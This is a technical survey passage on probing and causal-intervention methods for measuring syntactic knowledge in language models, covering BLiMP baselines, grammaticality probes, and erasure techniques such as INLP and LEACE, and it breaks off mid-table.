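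Kodner and Gupta (2020), in *Overestimation of Syntactic Representation in Neural Language Models*, repeated the test on two baselines, using a model that only counts sequences of up to four words and the original LSTMs adapted on sentences with shuffled words. Each baseline showed the expected advantage for six of the seven sentence types. The effects were smaller than in the original study, but the baselines still passed the test because that study had set no minimum size for a meaningful effect.

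An untrained network would not have revealed this problem, because it has learned neither syntax nor which words occur together. The same gap remains in the perturbation experiments. The RoBERTa model pretrained on shuffled sentences, which Vigneaux and colleagues used, would help fill it.

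## Syntactic probes against the model's behaviour

Kodner and Gupta's word-counting model passed a priming test for syntax, and a system without any grammar could also do well on minimal pairs, which researchers use to measure what a language model knows about grammar. It helps to know how well such a system does on minimal pairs before comparing probe scores with the language model's results on them.

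### N-gram models and surface rules on BLiMP

An n-gram model predicts each word from the few words before it, using counts from a corpus. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019), in *BLiMP*, trained a 5-gram model, which uses the previous four words, on 3.1 billion tokens of news text. It preferred the grammatical sentence in 61.2% of pairs, where guessing gives 50%. GPT-2-large, a model from 2019, reached 81.5%, and individual people 88.6%. Counting short word sequences is therefore enough for about a third of GPT-2-large's lead over guessing, and for far more than that in some categories:

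| Category | 5-gram | GPT-2-large | Lead of GPT-2-large | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular forms ("hid", "hidden") | 79.5% | 84.1% | 4.6 points | 97.0% |
| Argument structure | 71.9% | 78.3% | 6.4 points | 90.0% |
| Subject-verb agreement | 60.3% | 89.0% | 28.7 points | 90.9% |
| Negative polarity items | 45.5% | 78.9% | 33.4 points | 88.1% |
| Agreement of "himself", "themselves" | 47.9% | 99.6% | 51.7 points | 97.5% |

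Negative polarity items are words like "ever", which need a negation or a similar context. GPT-2-large scores lower on polarity items than on irregular forms, but its lead over the 5-gram model is seven times as large on polarity items. The polarity score is therefore the better evidence that the model has learned something beyond local word sequences.

A neural model's large lead over an n-gram baseline can have a simple cause. The 5-gram model does well on "that man" against "that men", but its accuracy drops by 35 points on average, to about chance, when an adjective comes between the two words, as in "that nice man". The neural models lose only 3 to 5 points. The 5-gram model fails because the exact sequence is too rare to count reliably, even though all three words fit within its window. The neural models' lead on these pairs shows that they generalise across adjectives, which is a weaker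 ability than knowing sentence structure.

In *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023) wrote a surface rule for each of BLiMP's 67 constructions. The rules refer only to particular words, endings, positions or sentence length. One rule picks the sentence without "ever". Another picks the sentence in which an even number of words end in "s", and is right for about 80% of the pairs that contrast "themselves" with "herself". The rules' average accuracy is 84.35%, higher than GPT-2-large's.

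That average is not a fair target for a language model, because whoever applies the rules has to know which construction each pair tests. Some of the rules contradict each other. Compare these two pairs, with the grammatical word first:

- Danielle finds out **that** / **who** many organizations have alarmed Chad.
- Nina has learned **who** / **that** most men sound like.

The correct choice is "that" in the first construction and a question word in the second. A model that always preferred "that" would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second. The 5-gram model comes close, with 83% and 18%. GPT-2-large scores 97% and 56%, and people score 97% and 77%. Some of GPT-2-large's 97% probably comes from a general preference for "that", so this score alone would overstate its mastery of filler-gap dependencies. Averaging the two constructions removes the benefit of such a preference and gives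 50.5% for the 5-gram model and 76.5% for GPT-2-large.

Surface baselines matter most for models trained on little text. BabyBERTa was trained on about 5 million words of speech to and by children, and its developers tested it on Zorro, a simplified relative of BLiMP. It scores 78.91%, compared with 93.97% for the surface rules and 63.44% for a 5-gram model trained on the same text. On 11 of Zorro's 23 constructions, BabyBERTa did worse than a 5-gram model over either words or part-of-speech tags. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues conclude that success on such tests does not establish human-like knowledge of grammar.

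N-gram baselines are still useful for new test sets. In *BLiMPPI* (2026), a multilingual collection of minimal pairs for polarity items, n-gram models average 63.2%, so a score of 65% would be very little evidence that a neural model had learned more than n-gram statistics.

### What makes one sentence more probable

A model can also assign the right sentence a higher probability for an unintended reason. In an example from Warstadt and colleagues, "The cats are numerous" may beat "The cats is numerous" because "numerous" is much more likely after "are" than after "is", even if the model did not find "are" more likely than "is" after "cats". Comparing only the probabilities of the two verbs avoids this. The two methods gave similar results over many constructions but diverged on some, so the choice matters more for claims about a single construction than for an overall score.

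Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026), in *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, measured how much of a model's preference comes from the words that decide grammaticality. They tested four models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, using prompts that presented the two sentences of a pair in the right or wrong roles. For each token, they recorded the difference in perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts the text. On two BLiMP constructions, decisive words such as "herself" and "himself" explained at most half of the difference.

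This is a reason for caution, but it does not show that the models relied on an irrelevant cue. Changing one word also changes how predictable the following words are, and a two-sentence prompt has many of them. The result also comes from a different task than the usual comparison of two separate sentences.

### A regression over 32 models

If syntax probes measure what a model knows about grammar, models with better probe scores should do better on minimal pairs. Agarwal and colleagues tested this in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* with 32 open models, from a 14-million-parameter ELECTRA to Llama models with 8 billion. They trained three syntax probes on parsed newspaper sentences:

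- **The structural probe** predicts distances in the parse tree, as in Hewitt and Manning's work.
- **The orthogonal probe** does the same but can only rotate the hidden states and rescale each dimension.
- **The head word probe** predicts which word each word depends on, and so has to get the direction of the link right.

To reduce the influence of word meaning, they subtracted each word's input vector from its hidden state before training the probe. They picked the layer with the best score on newspaper text and then measured how well the probe parsed BLiMP's grammatical sentences.

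A correlation between probe scores and BLiMP accuracy would be ambiguous, because both could depend on the general quality of the hidden states. A larger model with more training data may predict text better and have hidden states from which almost anything is easier to read. Both scores would then rise together even if the model did not use parse trees to make its predictions.

Agarwal and colleagues therefore built a control probe for a task that needs good hidden states but no syntax. The probe takes two words from a sentence that have the same part of speech and predicts the distance between their GloVe vectors. GloVe vectors are static, so the correct answer does not depend on the sentence. Restricting the pairs to a single part of speech prevents the probe from succeeding by telling nouns from verbs. To check that the probe's output did not depend on context either, they ran it on 500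 words in ten contexts each. The output for each word hardly varied.

The regression treats each model as one data point:

y = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + ε

Here y is the model's BLiMP accuracy, x₁ is its syntax probe score, x₂ is its control probe score, and ε is the part of y that the scores don't explain. Agarwal and colleagues fitted the equation first without x₂ and then with it. If general quality were behind the correlation, β₁ should shrink towards zero when x₂ is added. Adjusted R² is the share of the variation in y across models that the equation explains, with a deduction for each predictor, so it can fall below zero.

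| Syntax probe | β₁ alone | p | Adjusted R² | β₁ with control | Adjusted R² with control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 | 0.109 | 0.051 |
| Orthogonal | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 | 0.102 | 0.041 |
| Head word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 | −0.048 | 0.091 |

A model whose structural probe scores 10 points higher does about 1.3 points better on BLiMP, but this difference is not statistically significant. The control therefore had little effect to account for, and it was also a weak predictor of BLiMP scores. On the layers chosen for the structural probe, it explained only about 3% of the differences between models by itself. If the syntax probes had predicted BLiMP well, this control might not have been enough to rule out general model quality as the reason, and model size or prediction loss would have been useful additional controls.

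### The exception for "himself" and "themselves"

Agarwal and colleagues repeated the regressions for thirteen categories of BLiMP and corrected for the number of tests. Subject-verb agreement and filler-gap dependencies, which seem to depend most on sentence structure, showed no relation to the probes. Only anaphor agreement, which covers words like "himself" and "themselves", showed one. The structural probe explained 27% of the differences between models in this category (p = 0.019) and the orthogonal probe 36% (p = 0.002), but the head word probe explained almost nothing.

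Adding the control left the structural probe's slope for this category nearly unchanged, so general quality, as the control measures it, does not explain the exception. Agarwal and colleagues still consider it probably spurious, because the control probe, whose training task involves no grammar, also predicted one BLiMP category. It explained 30% of the differences on irregular forms (p = 0.009). A syntax probe's success on a single category is therefore weak evidence of a real relationship.

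The argument is reasonable, but irregular forms are a poor example of an unrelated category. That "hidden" is a participle and "hid" a past tense is a fact about individual words, which a probe for word vectors might well pick up. A stronger reason for doubt is that most models are close to perfect on anaphor agreement (GPT-2-large reached 99.6%), so the correlation may depend on a few weak models.

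### Matching the probe and the model sentence by sentence

A probe's average score includes many links that have nothing to do with the contrast in a minimal pair. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also looked at the link that should matter most. In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", this critical edge connects "prints" with "aggravate". A model that represents this edge has the information to prefer "aggravate" over "aggravates". They checked four of the hardest constructions, two for agreement and two for filler-gap dependencies. For most models, in three of the four constructions, the probe and the model were both right or both wrong in only 40% to 60% of cases.

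This match rate needs a baseline too. Suppose the probe finds the critical edge in 90% of sentences and the model gets 50% of the pairs right. If their errors had nothing to do with each other, they would match in

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 50% of cases.

Even if the model succeeded only on sentences where the probe found the edge, the match rate could not exceed 60%. A rate of 40% to 60% is thus about what unrelated errors would produce, but it can also occur with a strong link if the probe's and model's success rates are far apart. Comparing each model's match rate with the rate expected from unrelated errors and the maximum possible rate would distinguish the two cases.

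Some of the mismatches may also be failures of the probe. The filler-gap edges connect a fronted "who" or "what" to a verb later in the sentence, and *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* documents that probes tend to miss links between distant words. A missed edge is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

Finally, Agarwal and colleagues compared whole-tree scores within each model. Only 8 of the 67 constructions had at least five models whose parse trees were significantly better on the pairs the models got right than on those they got wrong.

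### What a null result over 32 models excludes

A p-value of 0.117 does not rule out a relation. An adjusted R² of 0.049 with 32 models corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.07 to 0.58. If the true correlation were 0.3, a study of this size would fail to detect it about six times in ten. The true correlation would have to be nearly 0.5 for an 80% chance of detection. For the head word probe, the interval is about −0.35 to 0.35.

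These intervals are probably too narrow because they assume the models are independent. Four of the 32 models are versions of GPT-2, four are versions of Pythia and five belong to the Llama family. Models in the same family share much of their design and training data.

The study does rule out the very strong correlation needed to use probe scores in place of minimal pairs. Even a correlation of 0.58 would leave two thirds of the variance between models unexplained. Agarwal and colleagues write that probing "does not at all predict" performance on minimal pairs, but it would be safer to say that it predicts too little to be used for ranking models.

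The result is even weaker evidence about what happens inside any one model. If all 32 models relied on parse trees to choose verbs, and represented those trees about equally well, the differences in their BLiMP scores would have to come from something else. A regression across models would show no relation, even though every model relied on the trees.

### A probe for grammaticality

Parse trees predict only indirectly whether a model will prefer a grammatical sentence. A probe can also learn to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences directly, and the natural baseline is then the model's own string probability. This baseline works well within a minimal pair because both sentences have nearly the same words, length and topic. Between unrelated sentences, these factors can easily outweigh grammar, which is a known weakness. For example, "The key to the cabinets are on the table"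 contains a common mistake but probably scores higher than many long, correct sentences about unusual events.

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained such a probe without any sentences labelled by linguists. They took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and damaged a copy of each by inserting one to five random words, deleting one to five words, or shuffling five neighbouring words. They then trained a linear probe to tell the originals from the damaged copies using the hidden state at the last token. They chose the layer using held-out sentences of the same kind, not the test sets.

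The table compares the probe with string probability, normalised for length, on English and Dutch minimal pairs. The probe saw only English in training.

| Model | English pairs: string probability | English pairs: probe | Dutch pairs: string probability | Dutch pairs: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 79% | 84% | 75% | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 84–85% | 84% | 77% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 75% | 86–87% | 82% | 73% |
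| Gemma-2-9B | 75% | 88% | 86% | 84% |

On BLiMP's English pairs, the probe outperforms string probability in all four models and in two OLMo models, though by only about one point in OLMo-3-7B. On the Dutch pairs, string probability does better in every case.

The probe has a clearer advantage over string probability when the sentences are not in pairs. The measure is then AUC over all combinations of a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence. On BLiMP, string probability reaches 0.58 to 0.62 and the probe 0.71 to 0.79. Even in Dutch, the probe is slightly ahead on this measure in three models and well ahead in Gemma-2-9B (0.73 against 0.63). On a Russian test set, string probability falls below chance, at 0.44 to 0.47, while the English-trained probe reaches 0.58 to 0.65.

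String probability also outperforms the probe on some English pairs. On anaphor agreement, all six models score 98% or 99% by string probability and 90% to 98% by probe. On ellipsis, string probability leads by 6 to 16 points. In OLMo-3-7B, string probability scores higher in seven of BLiMP's twelve categories and ties in one. The probe still leads overall, mostly because of polarity items, where it scores 88% and string probability scores 72%. An average over BLiMP therefore hides how much the better method varies by category.

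The string-probability baseline may also be weaker than it needs to be. GPT-2-large reached 81.5% on BLiMP in 2019 using the sum of log probabilities, while the much newer Gemma-2-9B reaches only 75% using the average per token. Averaging can change which sentence scores higher when one has more tokens. In an invented example, a grammatical sentence has 10 tokens and a log probability of −40, and its ungrammatical partner has 11 tokens and −42. The grammatical sentence has the higher sum, but the ungrammatical one has the higher average, at about −3.8 compared with −4.0. Wang and colleagues report that the average worked better than the sum, but seeing both would be useful for minimal pairs.

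### Plausible sentences and random neurons

The probe might have learned to detect odd sentences of any kind, since random insertions often make a sentence absurd as well as ungrammatical. Wang and colleagues tested this on pairs such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle", where both sentences are grammatical but one is more plausible. String probability did substantially better than the probe on these pairs. This makes the probe's result on grammaticality more convincing, because a general detector of oddness should have done well on the plausibility pairs too.

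They also found a rank correlation of only 0.23 to 0.31 between the probe's score and string probability across BLiMP sentences. This is weaker evidence of disagreement than it seems, because most of the variation in string probability comes from differences between unrelated sentences. Two methods could prefer the same sentence in nearly every pair and still have a low correlation overall. Correlating the score differences within pairs would be a better test. Adding string probability as an input to the probe did not consistently improve its results, perhaps because the hidden states already contain much of that information. A separate probe predicted string probability from the last hidden state with an R² between 0.51 and 0.68.

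Wang and colleagues used random neurons as a baseline when testing where a model encodes grammaticality. They found the most useful neurons across all layers with a penalty that sets most of a probe's weights to zero. A probe on 0.01% of the neurons, about ten, still worked well on BLiMP. Probes on random sets of the same size, averaged over 30 draws, also performed well above chance, though the selected neurons had an advantage that grew as the sets got smaller. Some neurons therefore carry more of the signal than others, but it is spread widely through the network, so a good score from ten neurons does not show that grammaticality is encoded only there.

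### One direction for many constructions

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, used a simpler probe on 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They averaged the final-layer hidden states of grammatical sentences, did the same for ungrammatical ones, and subtracted:

θ = μ(grammatical) − μ(ungrammatical)

The probe classifies a sentence as grammatical if θ · x is above zero, where x is the sentence's centred hidden state. The difference-in-means direction θ has no weights to tune, which limits how much the probe can overfit its training sentences.

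The baseline was the same probe with shuffled labels. Li and Kim counted a probe as successful if it beat this baseline significantly and by at least 5 points over repeated runs. They based the 5-point threshold on another control, which tested probes at the token just before the two sentences of a pair diverge in grammaticality. No probe should work there, and the average differences from the baseline ranged from −2.6 to 1.7 points.

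They first found the direction using sentences from linguistics articles and a syntax textbook, then tested it on BLiMP. The direction succeeded on 13% of the constructions in the smallest Pythia model and on 94% in the largest Qwen3 model. They then computed a direction from each of 40 BLiMP constructions and tested each one on all 40. On average, 55.9% of these tests succeeded. Leaving out tests within the same category of grammar lowered the success rate by only about 2 points, so most of the transfer was between different kinds of rule.

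A direction for "good sentence" in a looser sense could transfer just as widely, so Li and Kim tested the grammaticality directions on 26 datasets that contrast other properties, such as whether a sentence is plausible, true or easy to picture. Only 11.2% of these tests succeeded. When they tested directions for the other properties on grammaticality, 11.5% succeeded. The overlap is small but real, and most of it comes from a few datasets.

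To see whether this overlap was responsible for the probe's success, they subtracted from θ the part that points along another direction φ:

θ′ = θ − (θ · φ / ‖φ‖²) φ

For example, if θ is (3, 4) and φ is (1, 0), then θ′ is (0, 4). The probe worked almost as well as before when φ came from the other properties, but it could no longer detect grammaticality when φ was the average of 26 directions from other grammatical constructions. The second result shows that the subtraction removes a shared signal when there is one, which rules out the possibility that the first result arose only because the method does nothing.

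Li and Kim also used a stricter test than correlation to check whether the probe was detecting string probability. They computed the direction from grammatical sentences in the lowest fifth of the probability range and ungrammatical sentences in the highest fifth. A direction that only tracked probability would have pointed the wrong way and scored at or below chance on new sentences. Mean accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model, so string probability is very unlikely to explain what this probe detects.

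Successes in this study can be modest. For the five models with the strongest results, accuracy on English averaged 66.6%. The 55.9% figure is the share of tests that passed a low threshold, not the accuracy of the probe.

### Why the studies rank probes and probabilities differently

Wang and colleagues found that their probe beat string probability on BLiMP pairs in every model they tested. Li and Kim compared the two methods on the same kind of pairs, and their probe trailed by up to 13.4 points in small models but led by up to 6.9 in large ones. Several differences between the probes could explain the conflicting results. Wang and colleagues picked the best layer, usually in the middle of the network, and fitted a classifier to tens of thousands of sentences, whereas Li and Kim always used the last layer and only 1,600 sentences. Li and Kim's results are better evidence of how simply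 a model encodes grammaticality, and Wang and colleagues' of how much of it a linear probe can extract.

Neither study contradicts *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*. The tree probes recover the structure of grammatical sentences, and the regression tests whether how well they do this predicts differences between models. The grammaticality probes learn nearly the same distinction that minimal pairs test, and they are compared with string probability within each model. A model could mark sentences as ungrammatical without encoding parse trees in a form that the structural probe can find.

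Both grammaticality studies find that hidden states separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in a way that string probability does not fully reflect. Li and Kim suggest that some of this information may never reach the model's predictions, in which case minimal pairs would underestimate what models represent. But the probe may also do better because, unlike string probability, it is fitted to sentences labelled good or bad and can learn from them to ignore length, topic and rare words. A 10-point lead for the probe could have either cause. None of the three studies tested whether changing a hidden state changes the model's preference between two sentences.

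## Removing linguistic information and measuring the effect

To test whether a model uses a linguistic property, a researcher can erase that property from the hidden states during a run and measure how the predictions change. If BERT relies on parts of speech to predict words, erasing part-of-speech information should make its predictions worse. It is hard to erase one property without also removing other information.

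### Erasure in two dimensions

A widely used procedure is iterative nullspace projection (INLP), introduced in *Null It Out* (2020):

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the hidden states.
2. Subtract from every hidden state its component along the probe's direction θ: h′ = h − (θ · h / ‖θ‖²) θ
3. Train a new probe on the changed hidden states and repeat, until no probe does better than always giving the most common label.
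4. Put the changed hidden states back into the model and measure its predictions.

Take an invented model whose hidden states have only two values. The first is 1 for plural nouns and −1 for singular ones. The second is 1 for living things and −1 for everything else. Suppose the first probe for number arrives at θ = (2, 1):

| Word | Hidden state | θ · h | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | (1, 1) | 3 | (−0.2, 0.4) |
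| rocks | (1, −1) | 1 | (0.6, −1.2) |
| dog | (−1, 1) | −1 | (−0.6, 1.2) |
| rock | (−1, −1) | −3 | (0.2, −0.4) |

The probe classifies all four words correctly, since θ · h is positive for the plurals and negative for the singulars. After one round, θ · h is zero for every word, but a new probe can still classify three of the four correctly. All four vectors now lie on one line, so a second round turns each of them into (0, 0). This erases both number and the difference between living things and rocks. Removing the direction (1, 0) would have erased number in a single round and left the second value unchanged, but a probe using that direction would have been no more accurate than the original.

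BERT-base has 768 values per hidden state, and each round removes up to one direction per label. For a property with 41 labels, 18 rounds can remove 738 directions. Removing any 738 directions would damage the model, so a drop in performance is weak evidence by itself that the model uses the property.

### The two controls of amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied INLP to BERT's last layer and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. They added two controls:

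- **Random removal** takes out equally many directions, chosen at random. If this does as much damage, the experiment gives no evidence that the model uses the property.
- **Restoring the label** attaches the true label to each erased hidden state, as 32 trainable numbers, and retrains the output layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss of that one property is enough to explain the damage.

These are the accuracies when BERT can see the word it has to predict:

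| | Part of speech, 12 tags | Part of speech, 45 tags | Dependency labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions removed | 264 | 585 | 738 |
| BERT unchanged | 94.1% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| Random directions removed | 89.7% | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Property erased | 61.9% | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Property erased, label restored | 97.3% | 92.7% | 73.8% |

Erasing dependency labels causes the largest drop, 87 points, but random removal alone causes a drop of 82, so only 5 points can be attributed to the labels themselves. Erasing the 12 part-of-speech tags causes a drop 28 points larger than random removal does, which is much better evidence that BERT uses those tags.

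With the word masked, BERT's accuracy was 57.0%. Erasing information about the 12 tags lowered it to 33.3%, while random removal lowered it to 54.6%. For dependency labels, INLP removed 820 directions from a space of 768 dimensions. Accuracy fell to 4.7% after both erasure and random removal, probably because nothing was left of the representation and the model made the same prediction every time.

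The dependency result also shows that the second control needs a baseline. With everything erased, adding the true dependency label raised accuracy from 4.7% to 20.5%. The label by itself helps to predict a word, whether or not the original model used it. A fair baseline is an unchanged BERT that gets the same label and the same retraining. For visible words, Elazar and colleagues found that this model scores 3 to 4 points above the original 94.1%. By that standard, accuracy recovers fully for the 12 tags, at 97.3%, but not for the other two properties.

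The loss of accuracy also varies by part of speech. Erasing the 12 tags cut accuracy on masked determiners, such as "the", from 82% to 17%, while random removal did not lower it. Accuracy on nouns fell from 43% to 34%, and random removal accounts for nearly half of that drop.

Erasing some properties that a probe could detect in BERT's last layer did not affect word prediction. A probe found the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the majority label, but erasing this information left word prediction accuracy at 94%. BERT may still use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much erasure harmed word prediction, though six properties are too few to rule out a correlation.

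### Removing fewer directions

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment with visible words and compared INLP with two newer methods, mean projection and LEACE. Both work directly from the labels, without a probe. Mean projection comes from *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022). For each label, it subtracts the average hidden state of all other words from the average for words with that label. It then projects out the resulting directions in a single step.

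| | Part of speech, 12 tags | Part of speech, 45 tags | Dependency labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 73.0% | 14.6% | 8.7% |
| Equally many random directions | 90.2% | 4.9% | 4.7% |
| Mean projection | 86.9% | 65.4% | 79.5% |
| Equally many random directions | 94.1% | 93.9% | 94.0% |
| LEACE | 90.2% | 71.0% | 86.8% |
| Equally many random directions | 94.0% | 94.0% | 93.7% |

Removing random directions did more damage than removing INLP's directions for two of the three properties. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues conclude that INLP cannot establish a causal link in those cases, but their measurements suggest that the control was too harsh. Many of INLP's directions overlap, while random ones hardly do. In their runs with masked words, removing 738 INLP directions for dependency labels reduced the dimensions of the data by only 425. Removing 738 random directions left vectors with an average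 cosine of 0.19 to the originals, about what one would expect if only 30 of 768 dimensions survived (√(30/768) ≈ 0.20). A fairer control would remove as many dimensions as INLP does.

Mean projection largely avoids this problem because it removes 41 directions for dependency labels, where INLP removed 779. Removing 41 random directions lowers accuracy by only 0.1 points, so nearly all of mean projection's 14.6-point drop is specific to the directions it chose. Restoring the labels brings accuracy back to about 97% for both newer methods on all three properties. BERT's last layer seems to use dependency labels, but most of the 87-point drop in the original study came from removing other information along with them. The new figures come from single runs, though the gaps are large.

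### Exact linear erasure

*LEACE* (2023) explains why averages are the right target. It proves that no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average hidden state. Equal averages are sufficient because, for a linear classifier and a convex loss such as cross-entropy, replacing every hidden state with its class average never raises the expected loss. After the replacement, all the vectors are identical, so the classifier can only make a constant guess.

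The method, least-squares concept erasure, makes the averages equal with the smallest possible change in mean squared distance:

h′ = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

Here μ is the average of all hidden states. W rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction, P keeps only the part that correlates with the labels, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For a property with two values, LEACE removes a single direction. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), for example, still uses LEACE as its main eraser.

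### Properties that occur together

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, raised a more basic objection to INLP. They proved that a probe can pick up a second property, even when the first is perfectly readable on its own, if the second also predicts the label among the words closest to the probe's boundary. Using both properties then separates the classes by a wider margin, so the probe's direction slants, like (2, 1) in the example. Suppose the invented model uses only the second value to choose between "who" and "which". INLP removes that value in two rounds, the model chooses less accurately, and the researcher wrongly concludes that it uses number to choose.

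Kumar and colleagues tested this on classifiers they had trained not to use a given property. One classifier judged whether a sentence contradicts another without relying on negation words such as "never". Erasing information about the presence of negation words eventually reduced it to random guessing whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the erasure data, which would wrongly suggest that it had relied on those words. Comparison with random removal would not expose this error, because the erased directions do matter for the task. Restoring the negation label might expose it, because the label can restore accuracy only to the extent that negation correlates with contradiction.

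LEACE answers part of the objection. If the four words in the example are equally common, the averages for singular and plural differ only in the first value, and LEACE removes nothing else. But suppose that 80% of plurals are living things and 80% of singulars are not. LEACE then turns (x, y) into (0, y − 0.6x):

| Word | Frequency | Before | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | 80% of plurals | (1, 1) | (0, 0.4) |
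| rocks | 20% of plurals | (1, −1) | (0, −1.6) |
| dog | 20% of singulars | (−1, 1) | (0, 1.6) |
| rock | 80% of singulars | (−1, −1) | (0, −0.4) |

Both averages are now zero, as the theorem requires. The sign of the second value still separates living things from the rest, but its size has changed, so a later layer that depends on the size would behave differently. Any method that makes the averages equal must change the second value here, because that value helps to predict number.

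Some information about number also remains. A classifier that guesses "plural" whenever the second value is positive is right 80% of the time, because the guarantee covers expected loss, not accuracy. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes the same gap for AUC. A nonlinear probe could recover number perfectly, since all four words still have different vectors, and the later layers of a language model are also nonlinear. Balancing the data before erasing, so that singulars and plurals are equally likely to be living things, removes the correlation between number and being a living thing.

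### Erasing and switching number

Subject-verb agreement is a useful test case because the model chooses between two verb forms. Lasri and colleagues used INLP to erase grammatical number from BERT at one position and layer at a time. At layer 3, erasing 70 directions at the subject noun lowered agreement accuracy by 29 points, while removing 70 random directions had no effect. At layer 11, erasing 26 directions at the masked verb lowered accuracy by 33 points, compared with 1 point for random directions. Erasure lowered accuracy at the noun up to layer 8 and at the verb from layer 9, so the number information seems to have reached the verb's position by layer 9.

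Erasing verb directions at the noun, which did no harm, is a stricter control than random removal, because those directions carry real grammatical information.

A researcher can also switch a property to its opposite value. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, changed hidden states as follows:

h′ = h − α Σⱼ (bⱼ · h) bⱼ

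The bⱼ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that INLP finds for number, and α sets the strength. In the two-dimensional example, take "dogs" at (1, 1) and the single direction (1, 0):

- α = 1 gives (0, 1), which erases number.
- α = 2 gives (−1, 1), exactly the vector for "dog".
- α = 5 gives (−4, 1), further out than any real word.

General damage to the model should push its choice between "is" and "are" towards 50% correct. An accuracy far below 50% means the model systematically picks the wrong form, which damage alone would not explain. Hao and Linzen used sentences such as "The author that the teachers admire ___ happy", on which BERT was right 91.7% of the time. When they changed eight directions at every position in layer 8, with α = 5, accuracy fell to 15.4%. They tried several settings and reported the one with the strongest effect, but the others showed the same pattern.

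Changing only the subject's hidden state in layer 8 left accuracy at 57.5%. The difference came from sentences with a second clue to number, such as "admires" in "The author that admires the teachers". In those sentences, changing only the subject's hidden state had no effect, which suggests that BERT encodes number at several positions. In layer 12, directions found at the subject had no effect, but directions found at the verb reduced accuracy to 7.6%, so a null result can mean that the researcher looked for the information at the wrong position.

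To check for side effects, they changed the representations of words other than nouns and verbs along the same grammatical-number directions. Perplexity on those words did not rise, but changing eight random directions multiplied it by 52.8. That increase is surprising because removing 45 random directions had little effect in the rerun of amnesic probing. The difference is probably due to the strength of the intervention, since α = 5 multiplies the value along each direction by −4, whereas erasure sets it to zero. A random control has to match both the strength of an intervention and the number of directions.

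### Switching the boundary of a relative clause

In "The skater the officers love ___ happy", the verb has to agree with "skater", because it lies outside the relative clause "the officers love". In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) tested whether BERT uses this boundary. They used AlterRep to push the hidden state at the masked verb along directions representing "inside a relative clause". If BERT uses the boundary, it should then favour "are", to agree with "officers". They found these directions from past-tense sentences, whose verbs do not show number, so that the intervention would be unlikely to alter number directly.

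The probability of the wrong verb form was 8% before the intervention and rose by at most 14 points, in layer 7. Pushing the other way, towards "outside", lowered it by at most 2 points, but there was little room to improve. Among sentences that BERT had originally got wrong, the reduction reached 16 points. Several comparisons support the interpretation:

- **Sentences where the boundary makes no difference.** When both nouns had the same number, or the sentence had no relative clause, errors did not change significantly. General damage should have raised them here too.
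- **Random directions.** Ten random sets of eight directions produced very small changes that did not follow the predicted pattern.
- **Other kinds of relative clause.** Directions from one kind also worked on others, though less strongly, so BERT seems to represent part of the boundary in a general way.

Probes could detect the boundary at every layer, but only interventions in the middle layers had the predicted effect. Random directions did more harm in smaller BERT models. Eight directions are 1% of the dimensions in BERT-base but 6% in the smallest model. No layer of the smallest model showed the predicted effect.

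The effect is far smaller than the one Hao and Linzen found for number. They take such small effects to mean that the linear encoding is only a small part of how the model represents the feature. But Ravfogel and colleagues changed the representation only at the verb's position, and the effect would also be small if the model stored the boundary in several places.

### Measuring the intervention itself

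We can't be sure in any of these studies that the intervention changed its target completely and left everything else alone. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, used separate validation probes to measure how well interventions on BERT meet these two conditions. In "the boy with the keys ___ the door", the intervention targets the grammatical number of "boy" and should preserve that of "keys". They trained the validation probes on separate sentences in which the two numbers were independent, so that neither probe could infer one from the other.

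Completeness measures how close the target comes to its intended value. If p is the validation probe's probability for the original number after the intervention, then

completeness of a switch = 1 − p

completeness of an erasure = 1 − 2|p − 0.5|

A perfect switch gives p = 0 and a perfect erasure gives p = 0.5. The second measure is preservation. If q is the probability that "keys" is plural before the intervention and q′ the probability afterwards, then

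preservation = 1 − |q′ − q| / max(q, 1 − q)

For example, a fall from 0.8 to 0.6 gives 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. Canby and colleagues call this measure "selectivity", but it is unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's selectivity, which is the difference in accuracy between a linguistic task and a control task. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and preservation, so it is low if either is low.

| Method, final layer | Completeness | Preservation | Reliability |
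|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep (linear switch) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM (nonlinear switch) | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP (linear erasure) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE (linear erasure) | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

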